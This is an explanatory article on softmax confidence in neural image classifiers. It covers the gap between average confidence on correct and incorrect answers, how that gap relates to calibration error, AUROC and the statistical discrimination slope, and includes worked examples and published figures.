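# Softmax confidence on correct and incorrect answers in image classifiers

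## How an image classifier produces an answer and a confidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one category, or class, from a fixed list, such as "cat", "car" or "frog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers (weights) that a computer tunes on example images. These networks give each answer with a number between 0 and 1, the softmax confidence, which people often read as the probability that the answer is right.

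Someone using a classifier usually doesn't already know what is in the image, so they can't tell which answers are wrong. They can always see the confidence, though, and if it tends to be lower on wrong answers, it can serve as a warning. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated health care, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence in a diagnosis is low. A simple way to check for this pattern is to run the network on images with known answers and subtract its average confidence on wrong answers from its average confidence on right answers. The difference is the confidence gap.

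### From pixels to a confidence

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be negative or positive and has no fixed scale.

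Johnson (2022), in *Linear Classifiers*, a set of university lecture slides, works through a photograph of a cat and a classifier that has only three classes. The logits are 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every number positive, giving 24.5 for cat, 164.0 for car and 0.18 for frog. Dividing each by their total, about 188.7, gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. Car has the largest value, so the classifier's answer is "car", with a softmax confidence of 0.87, or 87%.

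The photograph shows a cat, so this is a wrong answer with high confidence.

Many papers call the same number the maximum softmax probability. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses "softmax confidence" more loosely, for both this number and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities. Car's logit is 1.9 above cat's, and e to the power 1.9 is about 6.7, so car gets 6.7 times cat's probability. Because the exponential grows quickly, a modest change in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. If car's logit were 6.1 instead of 5.1, the confidence would be 95%, and at 7.1 it would be 98%.

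The confidence also leaves out the probabilities that the softmax gives to the other classes. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that these small probabilities carry information too. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. In Johnson's example, nearly all of the remaining 13% is on cat, the right answer, and almost none is on frog, which "car, 87%" alone doesn't show.

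### Why the confidence has a floor

With K classes, the softmax outputs are K numbers that sum to one, so their average is 1/K. Softmax confidence is the largest of these numbers, so it can't be below 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all the logits are equal. The minimum is 50% for two classes, 33% for three, 10% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand.

This makes raw confidences hard to compare across tasks. A confidence of 55% is close to the minimum for a two-class network, while for a thousand-class network it means that one class has more probability than the other 999 together. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) compares the confidences of several networks with different numbers of classes to decide which phase of a material an image shows. Raw confidences would favor a two-class network, since its confidence is at least 50% even for an image that fits neither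 class. The paper therefore rescales the confidences so that an image fitting none of a network's classes gets 0, however many classes the network has.

### Temperature

To make all of a network's confidences more or less extreme without retraining it, one can divide every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax.

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

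The ordinary softmax has T = 1. The cat photograph gives these probabilities at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Cat | Car | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 86.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 70.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 35.4% | 42.9% | 21.7% |
| 100 | 33.7% | 34.3% | 32.0% |

As T grows, the confidence falls towards its minimum of 1/K, and as T approaches 0, the confidence rises towards 100%. Car ranks first in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order. The network's answers, and so its accuracy (the share of images it classifies correctly), are therefore the same at every temperature.

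Guo and colleagues adjusted the temperature of trained networks, choosing the value that worked best on a separate set of images. They found that this single adjustment often matched confidence to accuracy better than more elaborate methods did.

### What training rewards

A network's weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty called the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, and Pearce and colleagues trace its pairing with the softmax to 1989. For a single image, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled class. The cat photograph got 0.13 for cat, so its loss is −ln(0.13), or 2.04. If the photograph had shown a car, the loss would have been only 0.14. The loss approaches zero as the probability on the labelled class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches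 0. A ten-class network that scores all classes about equally, as an untrained one might, has a loss of about 2.3 on every image.

Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of images. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the probability of that class minus its target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the cat photograph, the slope is −0.87 for cat, +0.87 for car and almost 0 for frog. Training on this image would therefore raise cat's logit, lower car's by about the same amount, and barely change frog's.

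This procedure could yield accurate probabilities because cross-entropy, averaged over all the images that could turn up, is lowest exactly when the network's outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes given the image. Guo and colleagues cite this as a standard result. But a network trains on a finite collection of images. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in answers that are already right, and nothing in the training images limits that increase.

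### Test sets and marking

A large network can get almost every training image right, so its performance on those images is a poor predictor of its performance on new ones. Researchers therefore measure accuracy and confidence on a test set, a collection of images not used in training. They often set aside a third collection, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the temperature.

This research often uses three datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images and the same split, but 100 classes, which makes it much harder. The version of ImageNet that most classification research uses contains about 1.28 million training photographs collected from Flickr and other search engines,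 in 1,000 classes.

ImageNet's organisers keep the labels of the 100,000 official test images secret, so researchers commonly test on the 50,000 validation images instead, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does. Guo and colleagues tested on 25,000 images and used another 25,000 for validation. So "accuracy on ImageNet" may refer to different sets of images in different papers.

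Every test image has a label, and an answer is correct if the class with the largest logit matches it. The cat photograph therefore counts as an error even though cat came second. The ImageNet competition had a more forgiving rule. An entry could submit a list of classes for each image and was marked on the one that best matched the label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*), so a list of "car, cat" would have passed. Softmax confidence belongs to the first answer alone, so the strict rule is the relevant one for the confidence gap.

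A single label per image is a simplification, too. A photograph may contain several objects, or be so blurred that people disagree about it. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard methods for adjusting confidence all take one label per image as the truth. Some researchers have collected labels from many people for the same image, as in CIFAR-10H, which does this for CIFAR-10. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the disagreement in such data as information about how ambiguous an image is. A sensible person might also have given some of the network's "incorrect" answers, so high confidence on an incorrect answer is not always the network's failure, though in most cases it probably is.

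### A number that looks like a probability

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so they have the mathematical form of probabilities. Penso (2025) notes in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that they may still not match the true probabilities of the classes. In the temperature table, the same network gives the same answer with a confidence of 98%, 87% or 70%, depending on T. Among all the images for which the network's confidence is 87% at T = 1, some fixed share of the answers is correct. Changing T would change the confidence in those answers without changing that share.

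A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

Only some networks come close to this. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a more modern 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Results for newer networks are more mixed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites later work by Minderer and colleagues in which vision transformers, a newer family of networks, tended to be better calibrated than convolutional networks like the ResNet on images similar to their training data. Networks can also be underconfident. Those in *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* were right far more often than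 their confidence suggested. There is no good way to know how often a particular network is right when it reports 87% confidence without checking it on test images.

A confidence score may still be useful when it doesn't match the network's accuracy. Answers given 87% confidence might be right 70% of the time, but 87% could still be higher than the network's typical confidence in its wrong answers. Pearce and colleagues note a similar tension in research on unfamiliar images, where papers routinely criticise softmax confidence as a measure of uncertainty, then include it as a baseline and find that it does moderately well.

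Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that softmax probabilities, taken literally, are poor measures of confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave an average confidence of 91% to images of random noise. They attributed this largely to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But the test images that their networks misclassified still tended to have lower softmax confidence than those they classified correctly, often by enough to help detect the errors.

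## Measuring average confidence on correct and incorrect answers

To measure the confidence gap, a tester runs the network on a test set, records the softmax confidence of each answer, and separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did in 2016. The gap is the difference between the average confidence of the two groups.

Suppose the test set has n images, of which the network gets n₁ right and n₀ wrong. Five quantities describe the result:

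- Accuracy: a = n₁ / n
- Mean confidence: m = (sum of all the confidences) / n
- Confidence on correct answers: C1 = (sum of the confidences on correct answers) / n₁
- Confidence on incorrect answers: C0 = (sum of the confidences on incorrect answers) / n₀
- Confidence gap: G = C1 − C0

*Histo-MExNet* (2026) describes a classifier for microscope images of breast tissue and gives the same formulas for C1 and C0 under the names "Correct Confidence" and "Wrong Confidence". If a network makes no errors on the test set, C0 and the gap are undefined. Setting C0 to zero would wrongly make the gap look very large.

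### A ten-image example

Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, car and frog gives these answers to ten photographs (the numbers are invented):

| Photograph | Label | Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | car | car | 0.97 | yes |
| 3 | frog | frog | 0.95 | yes |
| 4 | car | car | 0.92 | yes |
| 5 | cat | cat | 0.88 | yes |
| 6 | cat | car | 0.87 | no |
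| 7 | frog | frog | 0.80 | yes |
| 8 | frog | cat | 0.61 | no |
| 9 | car | car | 0.58 | yes |
| 10 | cat | frog | 0.44 | no |

Seven of the ten answers are correct, so a = 0.70. Their confidences add up to 6.09, which gives C1 = 6.09 / 7 = 0.87. The confidences of the three wrong answers add up to 1.92, so C0 = 1.92 / 3 = 0.64. The gap is 0.87 − 0.64 = 0.23.

The classifier's average confidence is lower on wrong answers, but its wrong answer on photograph 6 has higher confidence than two of its correct answers. That answer also affects the result a lot, because each wrong answer has a weight of one third in C0, while each correct answer has a weight of one seventh in C1. If its confidence had been 0.57 instead of 0.87, the gap would have been 0.33.

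### How the averages fit together

Mean confidence is a weighted average of C1 and C0:

m = a·C1 + (1 − a)·C0

We can prove this by adding up the confidences. Those on correct answers add up to n₁·C1, and those on incorrect answers to n₀·C0. Every answer is in exactly one of the two groups, so the total is n₁·C1 + n₀·C0. Dividing the total by n gives m, and since n₁/n is a and n₀/n is 1 − a, m = a·C1 + (1 − a)·C0. For the ten photographs, this gives 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.801, which matches the average of the whole column.

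Combining this with G = C1 − C0 gives two more formulas:

C1 = m + (1 − a)·G

C0 = m − a·G

When accuracy is high, 1 − a is small, so C1 is close to the mean confidence and C0 is below the mean by almost the whole difference C1 − C0. The mean confidence of an accurate network is therefore a poor guide to its confidence when it is wrong.

Accuracy and overall mean confidence together limit how far the mean confidence on correct answers (C1) can exceed the mean confidence on incorrect ones (C0). In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and reported an accuracy of 92.4% and a mean confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images held out from training. C1 can't exceed 1, so the correct answers contribute at most 0.924 to the overall mean. The incorrect answers, which are 7.6% of the total, must contribute at least the remaining 0.057. C0 is therefore at least 0.057 / 0.076,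 or 0.75, and the gap between C1 and C0 is at most 0.25.

### Published figures

Hendrycks and Gimpel published the first widely used figures for C0. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose test set also has 10,000 images.

| Test set | Classes | Error rate | Wrong answers | C0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.69% | 169 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.96% | 496 | 80% |
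| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7% | about 2,070 | 66% |

The paper has no matching column for correct answers, so the gaps are unknown. But since C1 can't exceed 100%, the gap is at most 14 percentage points on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100.

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, published both averages for four networks tested on the same 2,500 ImageNet photographs. Three of the networks are small, efficient designs with 1.3 to 3.3 million weights. The fourth, ResNet-50, has about 24 million. The paper gives accuracy, C1 and C0, and the last two columns are calculated from these.

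| Network | Accuracy | C1 | C0 | Gap | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.324 | 0.724 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.337 | 0.725 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.352 | 0.735 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.322 | 0.808 |

Among the three small networks, the gap grows with accuracy. ResNet-50 is the most accurate of the four networks but has the smallest gap. Its average confidence is 0.042 higher than MobileNet-V2's on correct answers and 0.072 higher on incorrect ones, so its gap is 0.030 smaller. Whether the smaller gap is a weakness of ResNet-50 depends partly on how a difference in accuracy affects the two averages.

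The paper's printed formulas for C1 and C0 leave out the division by group size. They multiply each confidence by the probability of that image, which is the same for every image, and add up the results within a group. For the correct answers, this gives a·C1, which can't be larger than the accuracy a. MobileNet-V1 could then score at most 0.645, but the table has 0.839, so the table must contain ordinary group averages. The paper's NetTrustScore, which combines the two averages into one number, also matches its printed values to within 0.001 when computed from group averages.

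Reporting both averages is more informative than reporting only the gap, since MobileNet-V1 and ResNet-50 have nearly the same gap at quite different levels of confidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) plot each network as a point, with C1 on the horizontal axis and C0 on the vertical axis. The ideal network is in the bottom right corner, where C1 is 1 and C0 is 0. Networks on the diagonal have no gap, and those above it are more confident when wrong than when right.

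Gaps are comparable only if they use the same kind of confidence. *TCMQA* (2026) measures the gap for language models answering questions about traditional Chinese medicine, using an answer margin that can reach 20 instead of a softmax probability. Qwen2.5-14B has a gap of 9.5, while Qwen3.5-9B has a gap of 3.1 at similar accuracy. The margins of Qwen3.5 models cover a much narrower range, so some of that difference may be due to scale. The paper also caps the margins at the 99th percentile to keep a few extreme values from dominating the averages. This is less of a concern with softmax confidence because it can't exceed 1.

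### Other names for these quantities

Statisticians have long used the same calculation for predictions of yes-or-no events, such as whether a patient has diabetes. They subtract the average predicted probability among people who did not have the event from the average among those who did. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2021) call the result the discrimination slope in *On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression*. A paper on diabetes risk in South Africa, *Effects of Different Missing Data Imputation Techniques*, uses the name "Yates slope", after J. F. Yates. Tue Tjur proposed it as the "coefficient of discrimination" in a 2009 paper cited in *Impossibility results for equating the Youden Index with average scoring rules* (Hoessly, 2024). Tjur recommended it for logistic regression as a substitute for R², the usual measure of how well a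 linear regression fits its data.

The confidence gap is the discrimination slope for the event "this answer is correct", with softmax confidence as the predicted probability.

G is also the slope of the least-squares line that predicts confidence from y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The covariance between confidence and y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or a·C1 − a·m. Since C1 − m = (1 − a)·G, this equals a(1 − a)·G. The slope is this covariance divided by the variance of y, which is a(1 − a), so the slope equals G.

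The covariance is one part of a formula that Yates published in 1982, and that Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, derives. The formula splits up the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. With confidence as the prediction and correctness as the outcome, it becomes:

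Brier score = (variance of confidence) + a(1 − a)(1 − 2G) + (m − a)²

For the ten photographs, the three terms are 0.033, 0.113 and 0.010, which add up to 0.156. A wider gap lowers the score if nothing else changes, but widening it usually means spreading the confidences out, which raises the first term. Yates noted that a forecaster can reduce the variance to zero by always giving the same probability, but this also reduces the covariance to zero. Similarly, a classifier that reported 80% confidence on every image would have no gap.

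A wider gap can therefore come with worse probabilities. Geroldinger and colleagues simulated small medical datasets and compared ordinary logistic regression with ridge regression, which pulls predictions towards the average. Ridge regression's median discrimination slopes were at least 20% smaller in every scenario. But it had the best average Brier scores in all but one scenario, and ordinary logistic regression had the worst in every scenario. The study used small statistical models, not image classifiers, but the same algebra applies.

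Some papers on classifiers call C0 overconfidence and 1 − C1 underconfidence. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) define the terms this way in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, building on a 2015 paper by Mund, Triebel and Cremers, and Grabinski and colleagues use the same definitions. The gap is then one minus the sum of the two. Wenger and colleagues point out that a classifier can be both overconfident and underconfident in this sense. The ten-image classifier is both, with an overconfidence of 0.64 and an underconfidence of 0.13.

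More often, a classifier is called "overconfident" when its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy. By this definition, the ten-image classifier is overconfident by only 0.10, and no classifier can be overconfident and underconfident at once. A reader who finds an "overconfidence" of 0.6 in a paper should check which definition the paper uses.

### Sampling error

Another 2,500 photographs would have given Wong and colleagues slightly different averages. The standard error estimates the typical size of such chance differences. For an average, it is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of how many there are. For the gap, it is:

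SE(G) = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of confidence among correct and incorrect answers. The incorrect answers usually contribute most of the error, because there are fewer of them and their confidences tend to vary more.

The gap is harder to measure for more accurate classifiers because they make fewer errors. If s₀ is 0.25, the standard error of C0 is about 0.005 for the roughly 2,070 errors on CIFAR-100 and 0.019 for the 169 errors on MNIST. The best version of Histo-MExNet classified 96.97% of 1,582 test images correctly, which leaves 48 errors and a standard error of 0.036. The usual 95% range for C0 would then extend about two standard errors, or 0.07, in each direction.

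ResNet-50 made 610 errors on the 2,500 photographs and MobileNet-V2 made about 782. The paper gives no standard deviations, so checking the 0.030 difference between the two models' gaps requires assuming some. For comparison, confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29. The last row of the table uses the largest standard deviations that the published averages allow, which would occur only if every confidence were 0 or 1.

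| Assumed s₁ and s₀ | SE, ResNet-50 gap | SE, MobileNet-V2 gap | SE of the difference | 0.030 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 and 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.6 |
| Largest possible | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 1.0 |

The second row is probably the most realistic. It puts the difference right at the conventional threshold of about two standard errors.

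The calculation treats the two gaps as independent, but both networks classified the same photographs. A photograph that is hard for one network is often hard for the other, so some of the chance variation probably cancels out, and the true standard error of the difference is probably smaller than calculated. However, MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-50 have the largest and smallest gaps of the four networks, and comparing the extremes exaggerates differences. If four networks had identical true gaps, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.010, the largest and smallest measured gaps would still differ by about 0.02 on average.

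So the 0.030 difference could be due to chance, and the 0.002 difference between ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V1 is far too small to mean anything. The evidence is much stronger that ResNet-50 was more confident than MobileNet-V2 on both correct and incorrect answers. Based on the standard deviations in the second row, those differences are about six and five standard errors. This leaves the question of why ResNet-50, which was clearly more accurate and more confident, did not have a clearly wider gap.

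Someone with the individual confidences could do better with a paired bootstrap, which involves drawing 2,500 times at random from the original 2,500 photographs, with repeats allowed, and computing both networks' gaps on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between the two gaps gives an interval that accounts for both networks being tested on the same photographs. Gogulapati used 2,000 paired resamples to compare different ways of detecting a network's errors.

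Medical researchers call the difference between two models' discrimination slopes the "integrated discrimination improvement", and they already report intervals for it. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) tested a model that uses laboratory results to predict which surgical patients would return to hospital, and compared it with an older scoring rule. On 19,331 admissions, the model's improvement over the rule was 0.126, with a bootstrap interval from 0.116 to 0.137.

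Using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would also divide the standard errors by about 4.5, making a true difference of 0.030 obvious. But that difference still wouldn't show that the ResNet-50 design tends to produce smaller gaps, because training the same design again from different random starting weights gives a different network. Gogulapati notes that resampling the test images does not capture that variation. Comparing designs would require training each one several times.

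### Pooled and per-class averages

C1 and C0 normally pool all the classes and weight every image in a group equally, so classes with more errors have more influence on C0. Gogulapati's network recognised 83.7% of the cats in the CIFAR-10 test set, 89.6% of the dogs and 97.1% of the automobiles. With 1,000 test images per class, that is about 163 errors on cats, 104 on dogs and 29 on automobiles, out of 708 in total. Cats and dogs therefore make up more than a third of the images averaged in C0.

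Pooling can also produce a gap when confidence carries no information about correctness within any class. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers of "car", all at 95% confidence, and 90 of them are right. It also gives 100 answers of "cat", all at 60% confidence, and 50 of them are right. Within each class, right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Yet the pooled averages are C1 = 0.825 for right answers and C0 = 0.658 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.167. The gap arises only because "car" answers are both more confident and more often right. It reflects real information about correctness, but a user who knew how often "car" and "cat" answers were right would have that information without looking at the confidence.

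*Answer or Defer?* (2026) examined models that answer yes-or-no questions about brain scans and state their own confidence. The averages work the same way for stated confidence as for softmax confidence. In the four models with the necessary data, confidence differed far more between "yes" and "no" answers than between right and wrong answers to the same question. Gemma-4-12B, for example, is more confident when it answers "yes". On IXI, a set of scans for which "no" is the right answer, its wrong "yes" answers had higher average confidence than its correct "no" answers, which makes its pooled gap on those scans negative.

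Computing C1 and C0 separately for each class, or for each answer the classifier can give, would expose such patterns, but each average would then be based on fewer images. If s₀ is 0.25, the standard error of C0 for the 29 misclassified automobiles is 0.046. ImageNet's validation set has about 50 images per class, so a network with ResNet-50's error rate would make about 12 errors in a typical class and might make none in some classes. Per-class gaps on ImageNet are therefore too noisy for ranking classes, though a very large gap might be worth investigating.

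### Keeping the test images separate

The gap, like accuracy, should be measured on test images that were not used to build the classifier. Gogulapati's network had an average loss of 0.0068 on its training images at the end of training, and 0.3789 on the test images. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 99% and 68% for the labelled class. On the training images, the network would have made few errors to average and had unusually high confidence in its correct answers.

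Validation images are unsuitable too, because they have already influenced choices such as when to stop training. Gogulapati kept the version of the network that did best on 2,000 selection images, where it was 93.95% accurate, compared with 92.92% on the test set. Some of that drop may be chance, but choosing the best of many versions on one set tends to favour one that scored well there by luck. To avoid this, Gogulapati divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five separate sets for different purposes and used the official test set only for the final evaluation.

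With a small dataset, such as a few hundred medical scans, setting aside a large test set may be impractical. Researchers can use cross-validation instead. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, measure on the fifth, and repeat until they have measured on every part. For discrimination slopes, Geroldinger and colleagues recommend either five-fold cross-validation or leaving out one pair at a time, made up of one case with the event and one without. They advise against leaving out single cases and pooling the predictions. Removing a case with the event leaves slightly fewer events in the data used for fitting, which lowers the prediction for that case, while removing a case without the event raises it. This makes the slope too small, and it can even be negative if the model has no real predictive ability.

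## How the gap differs from calibration and from ranking

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right, and ranking is how well its confidence places right answers above wrong ones. The confidence gap is related to both, but it can be zero when calibration is perfect, and it can change a lot while the ranking stays the same.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

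ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · |confⱼ − accⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of answers in bin j, confⱼ is their average confidence, and accⱼ is the share of them that are right. With five equal bins, the ten photographs from the previous section occupy only the top three (a confidence of exactly 0.80 belongs to the lower bin):

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 2 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
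| 60–80% | 2 | 0.705 | 0.500 | 0.205 |
| 80–100% | 6 | 0.930 | 0.833 | 0.097 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.205 + 0.6 × 0.097, or about 0.10.

With ten bins, the same answers have an ECE of 0.26. Four of the six occupied bins contain a single photograph, so each has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, which can't be close to a confidence such as 0.58. This matters less on a test set with thousands of images, but ECEs based on different numbers of bins are still not strictly comparable. Many papers follow Guo and colleagues in using 15 bins.

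### AUROC

Ranking depends only on the order of the confidences. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. It is 100% if every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and 50% if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. The curve plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of incorrect answers above it, as the threshold falls.

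The classifier labels seven of the ten photographs correctly and three incorrectly, which gives 21 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 18 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 86%.

Subtracting the incorrect answer's confidence from the correct answer's in each of the same 21 pairs gives differences that average 0.23, which is the gap, C1 − C0. The AUROC is the share of those differences that are positive, so unlike the gap, it doesn't depend on their size.

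Two classifiers can have the same gap and very different rankings. Suppose both give all their correct answers a confidence of 0.90. The first gives all its wrong answers 0.70, so its gap is 0.20 and its AUROC is 100%. The second gives half its wrong answers 0.95 and the other half 0.45. Their average is also 0.70, so the gap is still 0.20, but the AUROC is 50% because half the wrong answers rank above every correct one.

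### Two imagined models

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay about the same. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

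| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| C0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 50% | 100% |

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 95% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Model B's answers at 0.6 confidence are always right and its answers at 0.4 are always wrong. It is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.40, but someone who acted only on the answers at 0.6 would never make a mistake.

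Model B's gap of 0.20 doesn't reveal that its ranking is perfect. The ten-image classifier has a slightly wider gap and a worse ranking.

Neither model is better for every purpose. Galil and colleagues contrast the investor, who can decline to act, with a weather forecaster, who must make a prediction every day and so needs accurate probabilities more than good ranking. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, the rank correlation between AUROC and ECE was −0.44, so classifiers with better rankings tended to have lower calibration error, with many exceptions.

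For softmax confidence, perfect calibration and perfect ranking are incompatible unless the classifier makes no errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, point out that calibration requires the right mix of correct and incorrect answers at each level of confidence. At 70%, for example, three answers in ten should be wrong. Perfect ranking requires every correct answer to have higher confidence than every incorrect one. Both conditions can hold only if every correct answer has a confidence of 1 and every incorrect answer has a confidence of 0, but softmax confidence can't be below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Zhu and colleagues still found training methods that improved both calibration and ranking.

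### The gap of a calibrated classifier

As explained earlier, the gap is the covariance between confidence and y (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), divided by the variance of y:

G = Cov(confidence, y) / (a(1 − a))

For Model B, the covariance, a·C1 − a·m, is 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.048. Dividing by 0.4 × 0.6 gives 0.20, as in the table.

If the classifier is calibrated, the covariance simplifies. Among the answers with confidence c, a share c are right, so the average of confidence times y is c × c. Over all the answers, that makes the average of the squared confidences. Calibration also makes the mean confidence m equal to the accuracy a, so a·m becomes m². The covariance is then the average squared confidence minus m², which is the variance of confidence:

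G = Var(confidence) / (a(1 − a))

A calibrated classifier has a gap only to the extent that its confidences vary. Model A's confidences are all the same, so its gap is zero.

Suppose a calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy gives half its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. The variance of the confidence is 0.15², or 0.0225, and a(1 − a) is 0.16, so the gap is 0.14. This is less than half the difference between the two confidence levels, because most of the answers at 0.65 are right and lower C1.

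Because the denominator is the variance of y, the gap of a calibrated classifier is the share of the variance in correctness that confidence accounts for. This is similar to what R² measures for a linear regression, and Tjur proposed the same quantity as a counterpart to R². The gap reaches 1 only if every confidence is 0 or 1.

A model can be calibrated and still have no gap, because calibration concerns averages. Suppose that 90% of Model A's inputs are easy and it is always right on them, while the other 10% are hard and it is right on half. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so a confidence of 0.95 on every input is calibrated overall, but not within either group. To be calibrated on both groups, the model would have to give the easy inputs a confidence of 1 and the hard ones 0.5. C1 would then be 0.97 and C0 would be 0.50, so the gap would rise from 0 to 0.47 and the AUROC from 50% to 97%,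 without any change in the answers.

Multicalibration is calibration within many groups. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, discuss a result by Gollakota and colleagues that connects it to ranking. A sufficiently strong form of multicalibration is equivalent to a model being able to predict its own errors. If a second model can predict a classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, that confidence must be wrong on average for some group of inputs.

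Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, note that if a classifier's softmax outputs equaled the true class probabilities for each image, softmax confidence would be the best possible score for deciding which answers to reject. An ECE of zero is a much weaker condition than matching those probabilities.

### A wider gap can come from worse calibration

If every 0.65 from the earlier calibrated classifier, which had confidences of 0.95 and 0.65, were lowered to 0.40, the order of the answers would stay the same, so the AUROC wouldn't change. The classifier would be badly underconfident on half its answers, but its gap would grow from 0.14 to 0.26. Someone comparing the two versions by gap would prefer the one with the worse probabilities. This is a reason to be careful when comparing the gaps of classifiers whose calibration is unknown.

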